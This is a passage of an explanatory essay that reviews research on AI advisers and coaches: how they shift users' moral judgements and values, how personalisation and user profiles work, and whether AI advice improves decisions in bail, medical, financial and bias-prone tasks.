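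Lara and Deckers want the machine to ask questions instead. The user proposes a solution, the assistant examines it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would check the facts behind a moral judgement, ask what its key words mean, point out faulty logic, and mention where the judgement differs from common opinion. It could warn the user that they have slept too little to decide well. After the user decides, it could advise on how to carry out the decision. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara again argues for building people's capacity to decide reflectively instead of directly influencing what they do.

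If the woman said that moving would be selfish, a Socratic assistant might ask what she means by "selfish" and whether her partner is being selfish in wanting to stay. These are good questions, and she may never have asked them, but they aren't entirely neutral. Giubilini and colleagues point out that emphasising logical rigour may favour the view that moral judgements are claims that can be true or false, and so leave less room for emotion. The woman might feel sick whenever she pictures the removal van. That feeling could be the best evidence she has about her priorities, and an assistant that kept asking for an argument would teach her to discount it.

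Lara and Deckers raise another objection to their own proposal, that clearer reasoning may do nothing for someone with a weak will. They hope that good arguments will gradually change people's feelings too. They also expect people to find the machine more persuasive than a human dialogue partner, partly because people trust machines that have a good record. This is in tension with their aim, since someone who changes their mind because the machine is usually right is deferring to it, even if it phrased everything as a question.

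### Convinced or deferring

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested which of the two happens. They ran three online experiments in Britain using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The dilemmas were small and ordinary. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that they could get $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

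In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice favouring one option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. Who people thought had written the advice made no detectable difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

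In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o under another name. For half of them, the researchers had told it to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. The participants who got useless advice rated AdviceAI far lower than the others did, but when it later advised them on a dilemma, the researchers found no sign that it persuaded them less.

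The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. Some participants saw sensible reasons, some saw absurd ones, such as that laptops are known to become sentient, and some saw no reasons, only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not make it detectably more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong. This deference is slightly odd, since the adviser's identity and record seemed to matter so little.

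The averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without, so good reasons may have an effect that the study was too small to detect. The reasons were also fairly obvious. Most people can see that $300 is more than $200, and even the version without reasons reminded them of it. A stronger model in a real conversation might raise a point the user had missed, which could be more convincing than these four sentences. But the finding is mostly about how people read advice, so it may well hold for models after GPT-4o.

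When a person's values conflict, a coach has reason to avoid recommendations, because a bare verdict might sway the person without teaching them anything. Questions seem safer, though they could still change the person's priorities through what they draw attention to.

### A coach told to recommend nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 200 US adults. They gave participants three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time. One is almost exactly the woman's, with a better-paid, more senior job in another city and a partner who likes the city they live in now. Another concerns an 18-year-old who wants to be a personal trainer while his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from the family and the disabled younger sibling who depend on him. In all three, the person's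 own interests conflict with obligations to others. For each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

Participants had no AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, they were randomly assigned to one of four groups of 50. Three groups talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The models had the same instructions: to act as a "thinking partner", never recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and never argue for particular values. The instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same message, a question about what was worth weighing. The control group read a fixed, AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

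The questionnaire was based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. People rated how much they resembled short descriptions of a person, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, since someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

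*OC* is openness to change and *SE* is self-enhancement (achievement and power). *CO* is conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and *ST* is self-transcendence (concern for other people and the wider world). The multipliers are the numbers of questions on each value. A score above zero means that personal values outweigh social ones.

All four groups started below zero, between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chat groups had moved above it, and their scores had risen by more than the control group's:

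| Model | Extra rise in personal focus, in points | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These are small-to-medium effects, similar to those of earlier experiments that tried to change people's values. If the groups had started with equal scores, a random person from the GPT-5.4 group would score above a random person from the control group about 64% of the time. Nearly all of the change came from participants rating self-enhancement higher, and they hardly lowered their ratings for concern for others.

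By the end of the third task, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to tell apart from zero. Roughly a third of that narrowing came from a rise in the control group's score, and the rest from a fall in the chat groups' scores. The effect faded within a session of about half an hour.

The experiment doesn't prove that the models' own leanings caused the shift. The chat groups spent a median of about four minutes longer on the second task than the control group, and they had to type instead of only reading. Perhaps anyone who thinks harder about a stranger's career becomes more sympathetic to ambition. The dilemmas may also have contributed. The would-be trainer and the young man with the lease both want the personal option, so taking the writer's side would mean favouring personal values.

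Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models all lean towards the priorities of Western, well-off societies, which would explain why three companies' products influenced participants in the same direction. They did not score which option each participant's advice favoured, so nobody knows whether any recommendation changed. The participants were also advising strangers, and people whose own relationship was at stake might hold on to their priorities more firmly, or talk to the AI for hours and shift further.

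### Whether a coach can be neutral

A coach can stay neutral about which option to choose, and these three seem to have been instructed to do so about as firmly as possible. It is much harder to be neutral in what to emphasise. When someone asks what to consider, the reply has to put some point first and give each one some amount of detail, and it isn't clear how much attention to a pay rise, for example, would be neutral. The same was true of the control text, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI influence and doesn't show what people would have thought without either.

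Users are unlikely to notice a tilt like this. The participants liked all three models, and how much they liked one did not reliably predict how far they had moved. A company that checked its coach with satisfaction ratings would probably miss the shift. Unlike covert manipulation, this kind of tilt can happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose the woman with the job offer gets one of two replies. The first starts by calculating what the raise would be worth over five years, describing the posts the new title could lead to, and noting that a similar chance may not come soon. It then adds that her partner's feelings matter too, that moving can be stressful, and that they should talk. The second starts by describing the friends her partner would leave, the strain of weekends on trains if he stayed behind, and the resentment that could build up if he felt he had no say. It then adds that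 the job is a good opportunity, that the money would be useful, and that she should check the rent.

Each reply gives specifics for one side and platitudes for the other, even though both list three points per side, recommend nothing, and could end by asking her what matters most. The first reply also makes staying look like a loss. Even a single fact can be framed to support either choice. In the Reddit version, the partner dislikes his current job. One coach could present the move as his chance to find a better one, and another as one more upheaval for someone who is already unhappy.

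With the made-up scores from earlier, moving and staying tie when her career has half the weight. If the first reply raises that weight to 0.55, moving scores higher, 6.75 to 6.35. If the second lowers it to 0.45, staying scores higher, 6.65 to 6.25. If she had come with a firm weight of 0.8, neither reply would have changed her choice. So a slight tilt in a coach's reply mostly affects people who are close to evenly split, who are probably also the most likely to ask a coach.

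She can partly protect herself by writing down how much each side matters to her before she opens the chat, and by asking for the considerations again with her partner's side first. If she can wait a day before replying to the firm, some of the effect will probably wear off, since it faded quickly in the experiment. When the choice is this close, she loses little by her own scores if she chooses wrongly. Her partner could lose much more, because the decision may not be close for him.

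## Personalisation and whose values the advice should fit

A coach that already knew the woman with the job offer could save her a lot of typing. It might know that her contract has a repayment clause, that she likes short, blunt replies, and that she has usually put her career first. People call advice personalised if it takes account of any of these, but the first is about her circumstances, the second about her taste in style and the third about her values.

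Fitting advice to a user's circumstances is the least controversial kind of personalisation. Circumstances are mostly facts, so she can correct them, and leaving them out makes the advice worse. Vaguer prompts get poorer financial advice, for example. Adapting to her preferred style seems harmless too, although some people prefer praise, and a coach that indulges this will be less useful to them. Fitting advice to her values is harder, because a coach with every fact right can still misjudge how much she cares about each side of a decision, and her own words may not settle the matter. If she types "I always put family first", she could be describing what she has done, what she cares about or the person she would like to be.

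### How a coach gets to know its user

One way to personalise advice is to store summaries of past conversations. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote notes about each user after every session. The researchers instructed it to include detail, for example that someone has fond childhood memories of eating fondue, not just that they like it. The model merged the new notes with the old ones, and the result was included in the chatbot's system prompt the next day.

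From April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts mainly when users asked it to, and OpenAI found that these notes tended to become outdated. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also sorted through past chats in the background, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". In the June 2026 version, users can read and correct a summary of what it has gathered.

Another method is an intake survey, which gives the coach information about the user from the first day. Akbulut and colleagues asked people about their personality, politics, moral views, goals, hobbies and recent life events. The survey took a median of 26 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned the answers into a plain-English profile. For instance, a score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task".

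A coach can also be fine-tuned on its users' preferences. People rate pairs or sets of answers, and training makes the ones they preferred more probable. To fit individuals, the method that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested also learns a code for each user:

$$e_u = w_{u1}v_1 + w_{u2}v_2 + \dots + w_{uK}v_K$$

The components *v* are the same for everyone, and the numbers *w* set how much of each goes into user *u*'s code. The software places the code in front of the user's message, where it works like ten made-up words that only the model can process. This takes little compute, but the user can't read and correct the code as they could a written profile.

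Kirk and colleagues, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tried this on 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. Each person talked to four versions without knowing which was which:

| Version | How often people preferred its first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
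| Fine-tuned on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings, and the individual code added only about 1.5 points. The written description did badly largely because that version gave shorter replies, which people tend to mark down. A stronger model would probably make better use of the description. The fine-tuned versions were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings after a few minutes of chat mostly measure what people enjoy reading, so these results are much better evidence about style than about values.

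### The Anchoring Problem

The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to become. With every piece of advice, the adviser tries to narrow the gap between the two.

Suppose a user asks an AI adviser whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser checks its profile of the user's aspirations, which describes a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to vegetarianism. When the adviser mentions this, the user replies that the description isn't them at all. The profile may have been wrong from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old value and be making excuses because the food smells good.

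In Lang's scheme, choosing between a user's present and aspirational values is fairly easy. The adviser should serve the aspiration, at a pace the user accepts. But aspirations change, and they can also be vague, romanticised or contradictory. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values and aspirations the user now professes.

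A man might spend three years asking his AI coach how to get promoted at a bank, then convert to a strict faith and want to work for its charity. If the coach keeps advising him by his old values, it treats the most important change in his life as a lapse and keeps bringing up the promotion. Adopting his new values is much better, provided the conversion is sincere. But if he joined a high-pressure group three weeks after his mother's funeral and now asks how to sign over his savings, a coach that adopts his new values at once will help him do it.

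The rules have the opposite effect for an addict. A woman gives up drinking in January and asks the coach to help her stay sober. One Friday in March she writes that she has thought about it and moderate drinking is fine, and asks the coach to suggest a bar. If the coach chases the horizon, it gives her the name of a bar, whereas if it drops anchor, it does what she asked for in January, when she was thinking clearly. However, someone who gave up alcohol only to train for a marathon, and has now run it, might send the same message.

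A recent change of goals is harder to judge, even for a coach with every transcript. Suppose a couple have saved for a house for two years and now ask only about sailing round the world. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well models track their users, analysed 1,554 sustained interests and found that 77% were reinforced over time while 13% faded. A sudden burst of interest could be a short-term need, a passing curiosity or the start of something lasting. The couple's coach could reasonably help them plan a two-week sailing course and advise them not to sell their furniture yet. This serves both goals for a while, but it won't work if the house they want is for sale this week and they have to decide now.

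### Arguing it out with the user

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other before the profile changes. If someone says they have *never* held a value, the profile was probably wrong. If they say they *no longer* hold it, they have probably changed, and the adviser asks what happened. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more explanation than a small one. The user only has to show that their values have changed, not that the new ones are right. The adviser must also explain its doubts, and it can't veto anything.

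Feelings can help tell the cases apart. Guilt suggests that the woman who wants a drink still values sobriety, while feeling that the old aim belongs to someone else suggests that her values have really changed. Lang treats such signs as fallible. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and nobody would want an adviser to tell him to follow that guilt.

By default, Lang's adviser supports the values the user has endorsed on reflection, and when it can't tell whether those values have changed, it leaves the profile as it is for the time being. This approach favours people who argue well. An articulate drinker may persuade the adviser in five minutes, while a sincere religious convert who can't explain his faith gets more questions.

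In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that the adviser and the user aren't equals, and worries that the adviser could use this imbalance of power to manipulate the user. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, quotes a passage in which the adviser can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", which its superhuman recall makes hard to resist. Lang accepts this description but argues that overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist, just as it would be if 30 friends and relatives agreed, or if the user found the same pattern in an old diary.

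The reply works better for the drinker than for the convert. The 132 occasions are good evidence of what someone used to value, but every convert has a similar record until the day he converts, so the number is weak evidence about whether that day has come. Thirty friends would also have seen the man outside the chat, and might have noticed that he has been happier since spring.

Queloz also fears that personalised advice leads people to treat injustices as problems to solve on their own. A nurse on an understaffed ward, for example, might get help with her resilience when she and her colleagues could demand more staff. Lang answers that the advice would depend on the nurse's own values, and that a properly personalised adviser would take information only from its user, which should keep out third parties' aims. Lang concedes that making companies comply is a separate problem. It seems a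 large one, since a company chooses the coach's instructions and can change them quickly.

### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

Akbulut and colleagues tested how personalisation affects people over several days. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with memory, one with their survey profile, or one with neither (the control group). Participants talked to it about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on topics ranging from describing a healthy relationship to planning a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who started, 999 finished all five sessions, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

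The researchers registered five outcomes in advance and corrected those results for the number of tests. The other results are exploratory and uncorrected, so a few may be flukes.

| Outcome | Status | Change over the study | Compared with no personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | Rose | No clear difference |
| Self-rated disclosure | Preregistered | Conversations felt deeper | No clear difference |
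| Over-reliance | Preregistered | Measured once | No clear difference |
| Regret about sharing | Preregistered | Measured once | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking for advice | Preregistered | Fell for human advisers, except in the survey group | Survey group more comfortable asking experts |
| Competence and usefulness | Exploratory | Rose | No clear difference |
| Willingness to act on the advice | Exploratory | Rose | Lower at first with memory or survey |
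| Personal details, counted in transcripts | Exploratory | Rose | Rose faster with memory |

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Perceived competence also rose, and personalisation made no detectable difference to either increase. People noticed the personalisation, since both personalised groups rated their chatbot as knowing them much better than the control group did. Repeated use is the most likely reason for the rise, but the topics also changed from day to day, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

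Oddly, the personalised groups said they were less willing than the control group to act on the advice after the first session. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I would act on the advice" was 0.34 points lower with memory and 0.39 lower with the survey profile. The researchers suggest that people find a chatbot intrusive when it seems to know them too soon. But the memory chatbot had no memories on the first day. It differed from the control chatbot only in being instructed to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the gap. The trial's estimates show about half of the survey group's gap and three-quarters of the memory group's remaining by the fifth day. The trial recorded only whether people intended to act on the advice, and nobody checked whether they did.

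The change in comfort with human advisers matters more if it lasts. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, but the difference from the control group was statistically clear only for experts (about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale). The researchers had also changed their planned analysis for this outcome. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. This doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

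In the over-reliance test, participants listed uses for a paperclip with help from an assistant whose suggestions included ten impossible ones, such as slicing bread. The groups accepted similar numbers of these. This is somewhat reassuring about gullibility, but the task was very different from relationship advice, so it provides little evidence about whether someone would follow a bad suggestion about their marriage.

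### Private facts and old profiles

A coach needs private facts to personalise advice, and some of those facts are about other people. To advise the woman well, it needs to know that her partner dislikes his job and once gave up another for her, but he may not want a company to store that. The same details would also be useful to anyone who wanted to persuade her. In the DeepMind trial, the rate at which the memory group disclosed personal details grew faster, but the group didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate.

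People care how a system gets information about them. Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated the acceptability of methods based on what they had deliberately told the system at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them. Taking information back is laborious. To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any mention in the memory summary, files or connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The benefit of personalisation may also be modest, as personal data had only a small effect on whether people followed an AI's advice in a British trial.

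A wrong profile can be worse than none, because a coach with no profile would have to ask people what they value. Suppose the woman's coach learned two years ago that she gave her career a weight of 0.7, and that weight has since fallen to 0.3. Using the made-up scores from earlier, the coach recommends moving, 7.5 to 5.9. With her current weights, staying scores higher, 7.1 to 5.5.

Models are not good at noticing when a user's preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models six months of simulated conversations and asked which of five replies fitted the user now. One simulated user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct answers but never said so. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had kept only hard questions, which partly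 explains the low scores. On average, 29% of the wrong answers matched the user's old preference, when an even spread would give 25%, so the models were somewhat biased towards outdated preferences, but most of their mistakes were of other kinds.

Newer models had the same trouble on a smaller set of 200 questions. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon when the user stated the change in one added sentence.

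Training models to guess new values from life events would be a risky way to fix this. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the planned events they experienced clearly shifted several related preferences. A coach that assumed every new chief executive no longer liked Socratic discussion would usually be wrong, so it should ask users whether their preferences have changed.

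The instructions in the DeepMind trial made errors harder to catch, because they told the chatbot to use what it knew but not to mention that it had a profile. If the woman's coach did the same, she would see a sensible case for moving, with no sign that it was based on what she wanted two years ago.

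## Whether AI advice improves judgement where answers can be checked

People ask AI coaches whether a headache needs a hospital visit or how much to save for retirement. Researchers can count mistakes on questions like these, whereas nobody can mark advice about what to value as right or wrong.

### What counts as better judgement

A person's judgement has improved if they make better choices given what they could know when choosing. One result is weak evidence of this, because luck also affects results. Suppose a taxi driver has to get a passenger to the airport. According to a very accurate app, 15% of drivers who take the motorway arrive late, compared with 11% of those who go through an industrial area. The driver takes the industrial route, gets stuck behind a truck, and the passenger misses the flight. The driver still made the right choice, because that route had the lower risk of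 arriving late.

Many people would switch. The scenario comes from *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a report by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a British government unit. Among participants without AI, the share choosing the motorway for the next trip was 32 percentage points higher if the passenger had missed the flight than if the first trip had gone well. Trying both routes wouldn't teach the driver much either. If they drive each route once, both trips end the same way about 77% of the time, and about 9% of the time only the better route makes them late. To separate good judgement from luck, researchers look at many decisions or set questions whose better answer they already know.

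User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice improves judgement, since a user may be pleased with a coach that praised a bad plan. Advice can also make someone more confident without making them more likely to be right. Confidence is part of good judgement only if it matches how often the person is right, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% certain turn out to be true.

### Testing the person, the AI and both together

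A fair test of AI advice measures how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together. Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone and 75% right with an AI. If the AI alone gets 90% right, they would have done better to copy its answers, but if it gets 70% right, the two together do better than either would alone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether algorithmic advice improves bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash bail, a deposit with the court. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Another rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The study randomised whether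 the judge saw this recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

Mistakes are hard to count here because when the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have committed a new crime if released on signature. Random assignment gets around this because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime. If the judge correctly releases 60 of every 100 people without the formula and 63 with it, needless bail must have fallen by three per 100, even though nobody can tell which three people benefited.

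In the trial, the judge agreed with the formula about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the rate of mistakes did not change detectably. No group had its cases decided by the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even at the favourable end of that range, the formula would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Meta's Llama 3 when it was given the same facts. These results show why a judge may be right to ignore advice, although they are interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and neither system resembles a current chatbot.

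Even where answers can be checked, what counts as a mistake depends partly on values. The judge clearly beats the formula only if demanding bail needlessly is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't settle whether the judge or the formula is better.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

The bail result fits the pattern found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

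Generative AI has not changed this so far. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the newer experiments and extract their results, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

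A simple model shows how both results can hold. Let *A* be the number of questions that only the AI would get right, and *B* the number that only the person would. If the person accepts a share *s* of the AI's good corrections and a share *t* of its bad ones, then:

$$\text{right together} = \text{right alone} + sA - tB$$

Suppose that out of 100 questions the person gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. Only the AI is right on 30 of them (*A*), and only the person is right on 10 (*B*). A person who favours their own opinion might accept 60% of the good corrections and 10% of the bad ones. Together they would get 77 right, 17 more than the person alone but 3 fewer than the AI. If the person gets 80 right and the AI 60 (*A* is 10 and *B* is 30), the same acceptance rates give 83, which is better than either alone. If the AI instead gets 96 right and the person 60 (*A* is 38 and *B* is 2), the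 pair gets about 83, which is 13 fewer than the AI. So a better model can help its user more even as the pair falls further behind the AI.

The averages cover widely varying results and mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, so 0.53 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, so the models are mostly older than those in use in late 2026. The automated reading may also have introduced errors, although an agent from another company checked a sample of 30 papers and found no wrong numbers. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and experiments with divided work may differ in other ways.

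### Patients who did worse than their chatbot

The gap between a model and its user can be much wider than in these averages. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people worked on ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother feels constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The trial randomly assigned them to get help from one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

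When the models were given the scenarios directly, they identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their own sources.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. People often didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in wording produced very different answers. The replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart.

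Moderate losses at each stage can add up to a gap this large. Suppose 60% of people mention the decisive symptoms, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and 60% of users pick it out from the other suggestions. About 34% of people (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6) would then reach the right answer this way. These figures are made up, but they show why a more knowledgeable model would hardly help. Raising 95% to 100% would add less than two percentage points, while getting everyone to mention the decisive symptoms would add 23.

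When the task was to choose what to do next, the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%. The models' own errors were a larger part of the problem here, so better models could help more.

Newer models may at least cope well with ordinary wording. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families judged how urgently a patient needed care. The models were right 6.4 percentage points more often with messages in a patient's style than with exam-style questions. But no patients took part, so the test can't show what a frightened person would leave out.

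### A lifetime of financial advice

A vague question about money does harm more slowly. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated that harm over a lifetime in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot, describing their finances in the first, asking how much to spend in the second and asking how to invest in the third. Only about a third of the descriptions contained a dollar amount. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89, mainly with GPT-5.2. Each year, every simulated person sent messages written by a participant of similar age, income and employment, with the simulated person's own figures filled in, and followed the advice exactly. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random.

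In one example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 asks how to start investing fairly safely. The model suggests building an emergency fund, saving 15–30% of income and buying a broad stock fund. A second model converts this advice into amounts. It uses the middle of the savings range, which gives $6,633, and allocates $1,000 of that to safe assets and the rest to stocks.

The advice was generally sound. Nearly all the simulated people had a good savings buffer by 30, and their typical wealth at 65 was over $1 million. They owned diversified stock funds and gradually moved into safer assets after 45. By contrast, a third of the real respondents owned no stocks. The replies also covered points that people hadn't asked about. Emergency funds and similar cash reserves came up in 83% of replies but only 6% of people's messages.

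It did worse on finer points. It relied on round numbers, and it let spending fall by about half after a job loss even when the person had savings to draw on. When the researchers replaced the ordinary messages with a detailed prompt that listed every balance and asked for professional advice, spending fell less. The same model could evidently give better advice than it gave in response to ordinary questions.

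The cost of this was uneven. The table shows how the simulation turned out with messages from different groups:

| Whose messages | Difference in average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high financial literacy | −$45,878 | Fewer stocks |
| No earlier use of AI for financial advice | −$99,797 | Less saving |
| Women rather than men | −$59,890 | Fewer stocks |

Blumberg (2026) reports in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and so got less personalised advice. Women more often used words like "family" and "grocery", while men more often wrote "portfolio" and "equity". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the user's gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds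 of the difference in recommended stocks came from what women and men wrote, and the other third came from the added sentence alone.

These dollar figures are uncertain. For financial literacy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $97,000 less to $6,000 more, and for gender from about $121,000 less to $1,000 more. The percentage gaps, all between 4% and 6%, are statistically clearer. It's also debatable whether fewer stocks is worse advice. Stocks earn more on average but can fall sharply, so someone who would be very distressed by a 30% loss may reasonably accept less wealth at 60. The model may have correctly inferred that some of the women wanted less risk, or it may have repeated a stereotype, when it could have asked them how much risk they wanted.

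### Advice against common biases

In the medical trial, users failed to pick out good advice. The opposite problem, following bad advice, appeared in the BIT trial that included the taxi driver. In August 2025, BIT put four problems to 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Each problem contained a detail that should make no difference, and chance decided which version of the detail a participant saw:

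- In the sunk cost problem, a club has booked a hotel room for its meeting when a library offers a better one free. The club has already paid the hotel either $30 or $300, and can't get it back.
- In the outcome bias problem, the taxi passenger either catches or misses the flight.
- In the anchoring problem, people guess how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900) after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000.
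- In the decoy problem, people choose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer one that includes print. Half of them also see a print-only offer at the dearer price, which hardly anyone has reason to want.

One group had no AI. A second could open a chat with "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, if they wished. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but BIT had instructed their Pip to ask questions and give no answers. The table shows how far the irrelevant detail shifted the answers, so a smaller number means less bias:

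| Bias | No AI | Optional Pip | Required Pip | Required, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required advice reduced three of the four biases and worsened the fourth, all by statistically clear amounts. Optional advice clearly reduced only anchoring, and it probably worsened the decoy effect. The version that only asked questions had no clear effect on any of the four, though it made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent.

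When people saw only the two sensible offers, Pip tended to warn that the more expensive one was there to make the cheap one look good, and steered them towards the cheap one. When the offers included a decoy, Pip recognised it but still recommended the more expensive subscription because it was better than the decoy. When advice was required, the share choosing the cheap subscription fell from about 85% without the decoy to 55% with it. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, and no participant saw both, so people had little reason to resist the advice, as in the experiments by Landes and colleagues.

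The sunk cost problem is flawed because its two versions also differ in how much the club still owes. A club that has paid $30 owes the hotel another $270 if it stays, while a club that has paid $300 owes nothing more. Someone who likes the hotel could sensibly leave in the first case and stay in the second, so part of the 29-point gap may not be bias.

Uneven drop-out is a more serious problem. Among people who started, 94% of those without AI finished, but only 70% of those with required advice and 65% of those with the questions-only version did, partly because Pip took up to ten seconds to reply. If the people who gave up would have answered differently from those who stayed, some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse. BIT also took Pip away and gave everyone a new decoy problem and a new sunk cost problem. It found no clear differences between the groups, so Pip had improved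 some answers without teaching people to spot the bias themselves.

### Forecasting with a bad adviser

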